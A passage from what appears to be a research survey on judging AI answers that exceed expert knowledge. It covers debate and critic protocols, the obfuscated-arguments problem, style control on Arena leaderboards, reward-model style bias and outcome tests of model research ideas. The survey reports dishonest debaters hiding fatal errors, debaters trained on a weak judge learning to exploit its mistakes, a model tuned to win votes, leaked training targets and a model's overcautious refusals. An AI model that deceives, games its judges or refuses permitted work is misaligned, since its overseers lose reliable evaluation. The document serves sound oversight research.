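Model judges in the same study gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be chance. A debate gives the judge a prepared case for the wrong answer as well as for the right one. If a weak judge would have answered correctly alone, the case for the wrong answer can apparently hurt its accuracy more than the case for the right answer helps.

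### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for these uneven results. The researchers used programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution and also played a critic that could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model, which saw everything, judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

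| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) |

In the three successful pairings, the judges' false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected correct solutions barely more often than before. The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and it often gave the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program failed. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the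 successful ones also used the most capable models.

A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues suggest that before relying on a critic, a developer should test whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Both tests need questions with known answers.

Human judges may also be reluctant to check the answer. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), it is hard to help people once they have seen an answer from an AI system they know is mostly right. A model that could seriously claim to surpass experts would be known for being mostly right.

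### Errors that neither side can find

An opponent can only point to a flaw it has found. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that in debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. It called this the obfuscated-arguments problem. The honest debater may know from her own reasoning that the conclusion is false, but she can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere.

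Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A standard test shows that the number has smaller prime factors but doesn't reveal them. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can split the claim in two, saying that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one half must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false half could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would work, because a judge could learn to distrust it. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, since honest ones also ran to dozens of steps.

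Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all necessary, and one is false. The judge has time to check 20. If the opponent can't say where to look, the judge has a 2% chance of checking the false step. A sound argument always passes the 20 checks, and the flawed one passes 98% of the time, so passing is almost no evidence that the argument is sound. If 100 of the steps were false, 20 random checks would find at least one of them about 88% of the time.

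The debaters could state probabilities instead. The dishonest one says each step has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, which makes the conclusion 99.9% likely if errors are independent. Her opponent says the chance is one in a thousand, which makes the conclusion 37% likely. To decide between them, the judge would have to tell whether a single step is 99.9999% or 99.9% certain, and people can't judge that finely. A formal proof would avoid the problem.

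Barnes and Christiano found remedies for simpler tricks. Debaters sometimes made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved at the moment it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was later disputed, so a dishonest debater has to decide every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself. This cross-examination exposes evasion, but it can't reveal an error that the questioner doesn't know how to look for.

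### Prover-estimator debate

One response is to make debaters write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed such debates so that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent who uses vastly more. For the software change, though, the debaters would have to document how and why every part of the program works.

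Prover-estimator debate, the later design by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the argument short by giving the two sides different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator states how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the procedure on that smaller claim until they reach one that a person can judge. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

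In the 1,000-step example, the estimator can call every step 99.9% likely to be correct, which makes the conclusion only 37% likely. The prover can't locate the false step any better than the estimator can, so it can't pick out a clearly wrong estimate, and it loses even though nobody has found the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this design, an honest estimator with computing power comparable to a dishonest prover's can win against her on average, even if she has built her argument so that neither of them can find the error. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. Both results assume that debaters can keep breaking the problem down until they reach questions that people judge correctly.

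The stability condition excludes some correct arguments. A chain of 1,000 true and necessary steps is unstable, because lowering each step's probability from 99.9999% to 99.9% lowers the conclusion's probability from near certainty to 37%. Someone making this argument would lose unless they found another way to support the conclusion. A stable argument has overlapping support, as when a program passes many tests and no single test is decisive. The design rejects unstable arguments because it can't separate the true ones from the false. This is sensible for safety, but a correct claim that goes beyond expert knowledge may depend on a chain like this.

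An earlier version of the theorem had a mistake of this hard-to-find kind in its definition of stability, which made the main result wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026.

The theorems also describe what the best strategies achieve, but training may not lead real models to those strategies. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on the verdicts of a weaker judge model. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors.

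### What an answer proves by surviving

When an answer survives the opponent's attack, the judge learns that an opponent of this strength, with these incentives and this much time, found no flaw that she could recognise. The value of this evidence depends on how often the same opponent defeats wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, the opponent finds a flaw in 80% of those, and the judge recognises the flaw 90% of the time. Then 28% of the wrong answers survive. If 95% of the correct answers also survive, about 77% of the surviving answers are correct.

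With a weaker opponent who finds only 10% of the flaws, 91% of the wrong answers survive, and just 51% of the survivors are correct. In both cases, the judge sees an answer that nobody refuted. Human experts are the weaker opponent whenever a model knows more than they do. They can still succeed if they have something the model lacked, such as more time or unpublished data. But Elasky and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues (2025) in which four kinds of oversight, including debate, all failed more often as the model under oversight grew stronger.

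An opponent as strong as the model can still share its blind spots. If two copies of a model learned the same false result from a textbook, a critic who is free to agree will accept it, and a debater who must oppose the answer will attack something else. Copies can still be useful, however. The successful critics in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues came from the same model as the solutions, so a model can evidently catch some of its own errors when it checks an answer.

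Adding more copies of the same model probably helps much less than adding different models. Carro and colleagues found that when seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate as judges, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, while panels of models from several developers improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Models from different developers may still have learned the same mistake from the same published sources. An opponent would then need evidence from elsewhere, such as a new measurement.

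An opponent can make the judge less accurate when the two share blind spots. If a whole profession is mistaken, a model that answers correctly may lose the debate because its opponent can win by repeating what the judge already believes.

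## What changes when style is stripped out or answers are rewritten?

Researchers use style control to try to keep an answer's length, formatting and tone from influencing the person judging it. They either estimate how much style contributed to people's preferences and subtract that effect, or rewrite the answers before anyone judges them. Both methods can show that people preferred an answer partly for its style. But good style sometimes comes from understanding, so removing it can remove real quality. A false claim can also still persuade people through its content.

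### Taking length out of a vote

Chatbot Arena, the website where users compare answers from two unnamed models, now goes by the name Arena. Its operators turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength, β, and uses the differences in strength to predict who wins. Style control adds a second term:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · (x_A − x_B))

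The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any score *z* into a probability. The variable *x* measures a feature of each answer, such as its length, and γ is the weight of that feature in people's votes. A computer finds the values of β and γ that best fit all the votes together.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B. Without the style term, their strengths would differ by 0.405, because σ(0.405) = 0.60. Now suppose A's answers are 600 tokens long, B's are 300, and each extra 100 tokens adds 0.135 to the score. A's extra 300 tokens then account for 3 × 0.135 = 0.405, which leaves no difference in strength. The formula therefore predicts that each model would win half the votes if their answers were equally long.

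γ can be estimated only if the length gap between paired answers varies. If A's answers are always 300 tokens longer than B's, the votes between these two models can't show whether people prefer A or prefer longer answers. The estimate then has to come from votes between other models, on the assumption that 100 extra tokens affect votes equally whichever models are compared.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which ten AI agents each trained the same base model into an assistant, and people compared the results with NVIDIA's own version. In a targeted set of 65 comparisons, NVIDIA's version won 39 times and lost 18 times against the one trained by GPT-6 Astra. When Huang and colleagues controlled for length and formatting in October 2026, the two had almost the same rating (1,061 and 1,054).

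### From AlpacaEval to Chatbot Arena

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) had already corrected for length in AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which GPT-4 compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. Developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues fitted a similar formula to GPT-4's verdicts and calculated how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

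"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval: A Simple Way to Debias Automatic Evaluators" tested its correction for answer length by telling one model to be concise or verbose. Depending on the instruction, the model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. But Chatbot Arena did not yet correct for length either, so the closer agreement doesn't show that the corrected ranking better reflects correctness.

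In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, which few people expected. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compared some of the model's answers with those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

That August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) announced style control for the site, which adjusts for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each of these four features, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, so 500 tokens against 520 counts as nearly equal and 20 against 40 as very different. Length had by far the largest weight (0.249), followed by lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). The table shows how style control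 affected some of the rankings.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models fell and both Claude models rose, as many users thought they should. But the adjustment had no term for refusals. Refusals are usually short, so some of the losses attributed to brevity may have happened because voters were annoyed that Claude had not answered. Part of Claude's rise could therefore be an error.

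### The Llama 4 dispute and the current rules

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. It ranked second, or fifth with style control. The site's operators, then called LMArena, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the customized model's contests and added Meta's public version, which ranked 32nd.

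Style control moved the customised version by only three places, so the four features probably captured little of what the customisation had changed. In the same month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for the number of emojis and for sentiment, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Controlling for more features leaves fewer ways to win votes through style, but training a model on human preference can find features that nobody, including the developer, has thought to measure, such as subtle flattery.

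Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a company that publishes a score before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Companies may still test several unreleased versions privately. Arena treats a score published before release as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release. New votes correct for luck in the private tests, but they will still favour a version that the company chose because voters liked its manner.

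The leaderboard has controlled for style by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the operators stopped controlling for style in answers based on web searches, because style had different effects there. In longer chats, voters favoured the answer on the left and the model whose maker had also supplied the earlier part of the conversation, so the operators added corrections for both biases in May 2026.

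An answer's position on the screen doesn't affect whether it is correct, so adjusting for position removes only error. Adjusting for length can also remove a real difference in quality, because a longer answer may include a step that a shorter one left out.

### Whether the adjusted ranking is better

The largest recent study of this question comes from France, where the government runs a similar site, Compar:IA. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models. They measured length, formatting, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. Adjusting for all of these moved 36 models by at least ten places in the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, while GPT-5.3 rose 43.

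If the adjustment removed only bias, the new ranking should agree better with tests that do not depend on anyone's preference. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of models' ability, for the 38 models in both. The raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.72, the formatting-adjusted ranking at 0.70, and the fully adjusted ranking at 0.64. The formatting-adjusted ranking also agreed less well with each of six more specialised tests, although all of these differences could be due to chance. The benchmarks measure somewhat different abilities from those that voters care about, so the comparison does not prove that the raw ranking is better.

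In July 2026, style control made some changes to the live site's ranking that look convincing, moving GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. But it left Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in fourth while the more powerful Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th. People who already believe GPT-5.3 is the strongest model will find the adjusted ranking more plausible, but their belief isn't independent evidence that the ranking is right.

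Two explanations fit these votes equally well. If people like headings and bold text regardless of the content, the adjustment removes a bias, but if better models organise their answers more clearly because they understand the question better, it removes part of what makes those models better. On Compar:IA, models that used more formatting tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60), which both explanations predict.

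In the worked example, A's extra 300 tokens could be padding or calculations that make its answers more reliable. The votes, the value of γ and the adjusted tie would be the same in both cases, but the models are equal only if the extra tokens are padding. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

In the second round of the RSI Arena experiment, each agent received the votes on its first model and had three days to improve it. The median answer from the model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its length-adjusted rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's version to 35 below. It is unclear whether 61 tokens had been too few to answer people's questions properly or the adjustment subtracted too little for such a large increase in length. Across all ten models, changes in human ratings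 were unrelated to changes in benchmark results (a correlation of −0.19), so higher ratings are weak evidence that a model had become more capable.

The weights also change with the voters and the subject. List items and bold text were associated with winning in the first round of the experiment, but bold text had almost no association in the second (−0.007, down from 0.223). On Compar:IA, a typical difference in bold text was associated with 36% higher odds of winning on health questions and 15% higher odds on education questions, though estimates for single subjects are imprecise. Using one weight for all voters and subjects will correct too much in some cases and too little in others. Specialists reading in their own field may respond to style quite differently from visitors to a public website.

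### Putting every answer into one template

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes style control as asking what people would prefer if every answer had the same style. Style control estimates this statistically, without showing anyone answers in a matching style. An examiner can also rewrite the answers in the same style and ask people directly which they prefer.

The best-known example is a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They wanted specialists in language technology to compare research ideas from a model with ideas from other specialists, without knowing which ideas came from the model. The human writers and the model used the same template, with sections for the problem, motivation, method, experiments and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal into one style, with instructions not to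 change the content. One author compared each human proposal with its rewritten version to check that nothing had been lost.

In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human ideas from the model's were right 50% of the time, as they would be by guessing. This matters because reviewers in the main study rated the model's ideas as more novel, and a recognisable machine style could have raised or lowered their ratings. But a small trial can't rule out a modest ability to tell the ideas apart. If experts made 40 guesses and got 20 right, for example, their true success rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 65%.

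Rewriting can change the substance of an answer, a risk that statistical adjustment avoids. A language model doing the rewriting may fill in a vague step, drop a qualification that the argument needs, or replace an unusual claim with a familiar one. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and that rewriting makes 2% of the correct ones wrong and 10% of the wrong ones correct. The number of correct answers rises by only 16, to 716, but 44 answers have switched between right and wrong. If the test compares people with a model, rewriting could also favour whichever side made the mistakes that the rewriter can fix.

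Rewriting is especially likely to damage above-expert claims, because a rewriter trained on textbooks can mistake a correct answer that contradicts them for an error. Suppose that 20 of the 700 correct answers are of this kind, and the rewriter "corrects" ten of them. It would destroy half of the claims the test was meant to examine while damaging only 1% of all the answers. An author who checks the rewritten texts could miss this if the altered version looks more sensible to her.

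An examiner can measure some of the damage from rewriting by giving the rewriter answers already known to be right or wrong and counting how many change. Those answers should include some correct ones that most people in the field would reject. When nobody can mark an answer, its original author is best placed to confirm that the new version still makes the same claim. Human authors can do this easily. A model can also check a rewrite of its own answer, but it may approve a version that has changed.

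### One answer in several styles

Examiners can also make several versions of the same answer that differ only in style. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) did this to test reward models, which predict human ratings. In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A wrong version that differed only in naming "entanglement" instead of "superposition" scored 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

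For mathematics and programming, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times, then kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For general questions, they had it insert factual errors into correct answers, and people confirmed the errors. These answers were detailed and formatted, so GPT-4o also produced a plain version and a short summary of each. The reward models compared each of the three correct versions with each of the three wrong ones. The table shows how often three of the reward models rated the correct answer higher.

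| Reward model | Correct answer more detailed or formatted | Both in the same style | Wrong answer more detailed or formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork-Reward had the highest average score of nearly 40 reward models, but it did worse than guessing when style favoured the wrong answer. On mathematics, its accuracy in those cases was 28.4%. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did best when the correct answer was plainer. A correction that assumes every judge prefers long answers would make SOLAR's verdicts less accurate.

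The middle column is the most relevant to style control. With both answers in the same style, Skywork-Reward still chose the wrong one in about a quarter of the pairs. The matching was imperfect for general questions, where the detailed wrong answers averaged 406 tokens and the correct ones 351. But the lengths were almost identical in mathematics (504 and 500), which was among the hardest subjects for reward models.

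In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. With more data and larger models, the reward models became better at detecting deliberate errors and less sensitive to style. They did not improve in the same way at predicting people's subjective preferences, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to those tests favoring certain styles. Developers who judged their reward models only by agreement with such preferences could therefore see no progress even when the models had become less biased by style.

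People also forgive factual errors in a well-presented answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. Overall, the raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

A matched design could measure how much style affects experts' judgments of difficult claims. An examiner would take answers of known correctness, prepare a plain and a polished version of each, and show each expert one version at random. Suppose experts accept 30% of the plain wrong answers and 45% of the polished ones. Because the versions were assigned at random, the polish caused the difference of 15 percentage points. Vote counts cannot establish such an effect. Zilinskas and colleagues call for an experiment of this kind, with the content held fixed.

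The examiner would also need correct answers, because clear presentation can make an answer easier to check. The table gives two invented results for the same change in style. The last column is Goldman's quotient, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

| Version | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct rate ÷ wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 30% | 2.0 |
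| Polished, mostly more convincing | 75% | 45% | 1.7 |
| Polished, mostly easier to check | 80% | 35% | 2.3 |

Removing the polish would improve experts' judgement in the second row but worsen it in the third, even though the polish also led them to accept more wrong answers there.

### What still persuades after a rewrite

A faithful rewriter has to keep every claim in an answer, including the false ones. If a model invents a trial of 412 patients in which a drug reduced relapses by 31.7%, those details will remain in even the plainest rewrite. Their precision may reassure a reader as much as good formatting would. Referees caught false citations in ChatGPT's First Proof submissions because they knew the literature, and rewriting would have kept those citations too.

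Removing style also leaves selective evidence in place. Suppose two studies support a treatment and three find it does nothing. An answer that describes only the first two can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead. A rewriter who works only from that answer has no way of knowing about the other three. If the rewriter looks them up and adds them, the rewrite no longer controls for style alone, because it also corrects the argument.

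Confidence is harder to classify because it can be part of both an answer's style and its content. "This certainly works" may be more persuasive than "this probably works", but it also makes a stronger claim. Rewriting every answer to sound equally cautious removes information about how sure the model is, while leaving the wording alone lets a model that overstates its certainty keep its advantage. The examiner could remove confident language from the text and ask for a separate numerical probability, but someone would then have to check whether those probabilities are right.

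Even with perfect style control, people would therefore still accept some wrong answers. In the earlier approval calculation, more convincing writing raised approval from 60% to 70%. Removing the style would bring approval back to 60%, but a third of the approved answers would still be wrong, and the evaluators' votes would not show which ones.

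## What does waiting for the outcome show?

Removing the style from an answer doesn't show whether the answer is right, but people can sometimes test it by acting on it. An outcome is the later event or result that shows whether a prediction or proposal was right. In a trial published in 2025, reviewers scored a model's research ideas higher than ideas from human researchers, but the model's lead disappeared once other researchers had carried out the ideas. Outcomes take time, though, and a proposal that experts reject often never has one.

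### Recording the judgment first

To compare judgments with outcomes, an examiner has experts rate a set of proposals and stores their ratings. The examiner then picks some of the proposals at random and has other people carry them out. Someone who doesn't know the ratings or who made each proposal measures the results.

The ratings have to come before the outcome because people who know how a project ended easily convince themselves that they expected it. Someone who has read an enthusiastic rating may also look harder for signs of success, so the outcome has to be measured separately.

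The draw prevents two errors. If people carry out only the proposals that experts like, nobody learns how the rejected ones would have turned out, and these probably include any on which the model is right and the experts are wrong. Choosing the proposals that experts like also makes scores fall later, because high scores are partly luck. Suppose that proposals average 5 points out of 10 and that half of the variation in experts' scores is chance. Proposals that scored 8 would average only 6.5 if other experts rated them. An examiner who carried out only these would see a fall of 1.5 points that the results did not cause.

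### Research ideas before anyone had tried them

The judgments in the 2025 trial came from the 2024 study in which a language model rewrote every research proposal into one style. Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers $300 each to propose a new way of prompting language models. Each chose one of seven topics, such as factuality or mathematics, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied a proposal on the same topic. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. For a further set of proposals, a member of the study team picked the best model ideas by hand.

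In 298 blind reviews, 79 specialists rated the model's top-ranked ideas as more novel than the human ideas, with averages of 5.64 and 4.84 on a ten-point scale. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. The model's ideas also scored slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68) and slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but both of those differences could be chance.

There were already reasons to doubt these scores. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) and barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10). When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half, the two halves agreed on which ideas belonged at the top or the bottom 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human ideas also weren't the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in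 about the top 43% of their past ideas.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one idea each. The researchers named the topics they preferred and were randomly assigned an idea from those topics, without its author's name. Twenty-four got a model's idea and 19 got a human's. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper about their results. They could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. Another 58 specialists then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code.

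The table gives the average scores of these 43 ideas before and after researchers carried them out. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Score (1–10) | Model ideas, before → after | Change | Human ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 |
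| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. On every score, the model's ideas started significantly ahead and finished behind, but none of the final differences was significant when each idea counted once. Three became significant when Si and colleagues counted every review separately, which overstates the evidence because four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent. The trial therefore gives good evidence that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

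Luck in the first round of scoring could explain part of the fall. The 24 model ideas that researchers carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the two full sets of model ideas in the 2024 study averaged 5.48 and 5.57. The 19 human ideas they carried out had averaged 4.83, below the 5.10 of their full set. If these differences were pure luck, a second scoring would have lowered the model average by about half a point and raised the human average by about a quarter of a point. Together, these shifts come to about three quarters of a point, less than half of the 1.83 points by which the model's ideas fell more than the human ideas.

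The reviewers' comments suggest that most of the rest came from a change in what they judged. Before the experiments, they often assumed that a method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards, almost all of them considered the measured performance. One reviewer gave the model's "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low score because it did little better than a simple request for empathy. Another model idea had excited a reviewer because it included an analysis with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried it out replaced those speakers with a model. Researchers made this kind of replacement in six of the model's ideas and none of the human ones, though leaving out all six didn't change the conclusions. One model proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

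Within each group, reviewers' first impressions also predicted later effectiveness poorly. The correlation between expected and later effectiveness was only 0.17 for the model's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. With so few ideas, the true correlations could be about 0.4 higher or lower.

Reviewers scored the results too, so expert judgment remained part of the outcome. The effectiveness score comes closest to a measurement, because it rates whether the method beat established alternatives in the experiments. A score of 3 means roughly equal to the alternatives and 5 means mixed results, so the average idea from either source achieved little. People wrote all the final papers, so the model's prose could no longer sway reviewers. But only one researcher worked on each idea, and a clumsy one could have spoiled a good idea. Researchers with human ideas also worked longer, averaging 113 hours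 against 94 for those with the model's ideas.

### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, and several generations of models have followed it. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ideas from Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 without reviewers. A program turned each idea into code, ran the experiment and returned the result to the model, which then proposed more ideas.

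In one task, the models had to find a better way to train a small model to solve mathematical problems. The best idea raised its accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task. Because the search selected the best idea by this same score, part of that lead may be luck. The other task was to train a small language model faster. The best idea cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, still far slower than the human record of 2.1 minutes.

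Measured results can mislead as well. During early development, proposed changes several times let the small model see the words it was supposed to predict, so Si and colleagues had to close that loophole. Their averages also cover only the ideas that ran. On the mathematics task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% of its own ideas to run, but GPT-5 got only 42% of Sonnet's ideas to run. An average over that 42% leaves out the other 58%, some of which may have been good ideas that were hard to program.

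Other recent studies compare models' proposals with published papers. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the earlier work behind each of 11,683 papers. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the papers. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers rated models' proposals 11 points below human papers overall, the opposite of the 2024 ranking. They also flagged 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so the source was no longer well hidden.

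Neither comparison repeats the 2025 trial. Published papers mostly report ideas that worked, because researchers abandon many that fail. A fair comparison would set the models' ideas against everything researchers had considered trying, including the ideas they dropped.

Using a newer model as the judge doesn't remove the need for outcomes either. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) started with 26 early versions of research ideas. For each one, a judge model compared the version the authors later carried out with a quick rewrite by another model. The judge preferred the authors' version in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 10, and it contradicted itself in 3 when the order of the two versions changed. Nobody carried out the rewrites, so some of the 10 verdicts in their favor may have been right.

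### Predicting results that already exist

An examiner can shorten the wait by asking about finished experiments that the test-taker hasn't heard of. BrainBench did this for neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 journal abstracts from 2023 and wrote a second version of each with a different result. An altered abstract might say "increases" where the original said "decreases" (*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*). The test-taker had to pick the original.

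Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. The neuroscientists who considered themselves most expert on a question reached 66.2%. Luo and colleagues recorded which version each model scored as more likely text. The models gave no arguments that could persuade anyone, and the scoring needed no evaluator.

The models may have been trained on the original abstracts, a problem called leakage. Luo and colleagues looked for passages that a general compression program could barely shrink but a model could predict easily, which is a sign of memorisation. They found this sign in the Gettysburg Address but not in the abstracts. However, the check was weak for scientific articles, because those known to be in the training data gave much the same results as those known to be absent. More reassuringly, models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later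 ones, and a model trained from scratch on literature that excluded every test item also beat the experts.

Even without leakage, BrainBench measures something narrower than foresight. Models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the results, so they were evidently using the description of the methods. Yet *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at the test. Models can apparently succeed by learning patterns in published neuroscience, without following a study as a person would. The test also treated whatever the journal had printed as correct, so a model could gain points by sharing the field's mistakes.

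Models look less capable on a test that doesn't offer just two versions. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Some questions offered choices, while others required a number or a short explanation. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. The experts could tell which results were predictable. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the questions. The best models beat the experts' average, but that doesn't help a researcher decide which of the models' predictions to trust.

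A publication date protects against leakage only for models whose training ended before it, so the same 405 questions become less useful with each new generation of models. Data released after a model's training can also contain information that was already available. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested models on six datasets released after their training. Three came from new experiments. The other three recorded bicycle and bus journeys in June 2026, but the services had published similar figures for years.

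Producing new outcomes is safer. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions. They asked for improvements half the time and for plausible changes that would worsen the result the other half. Five models then predicted each new score. The table covers the 269 changes with a usable result and prediction.

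| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Correct direction | Predicted size of a change, relative to the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

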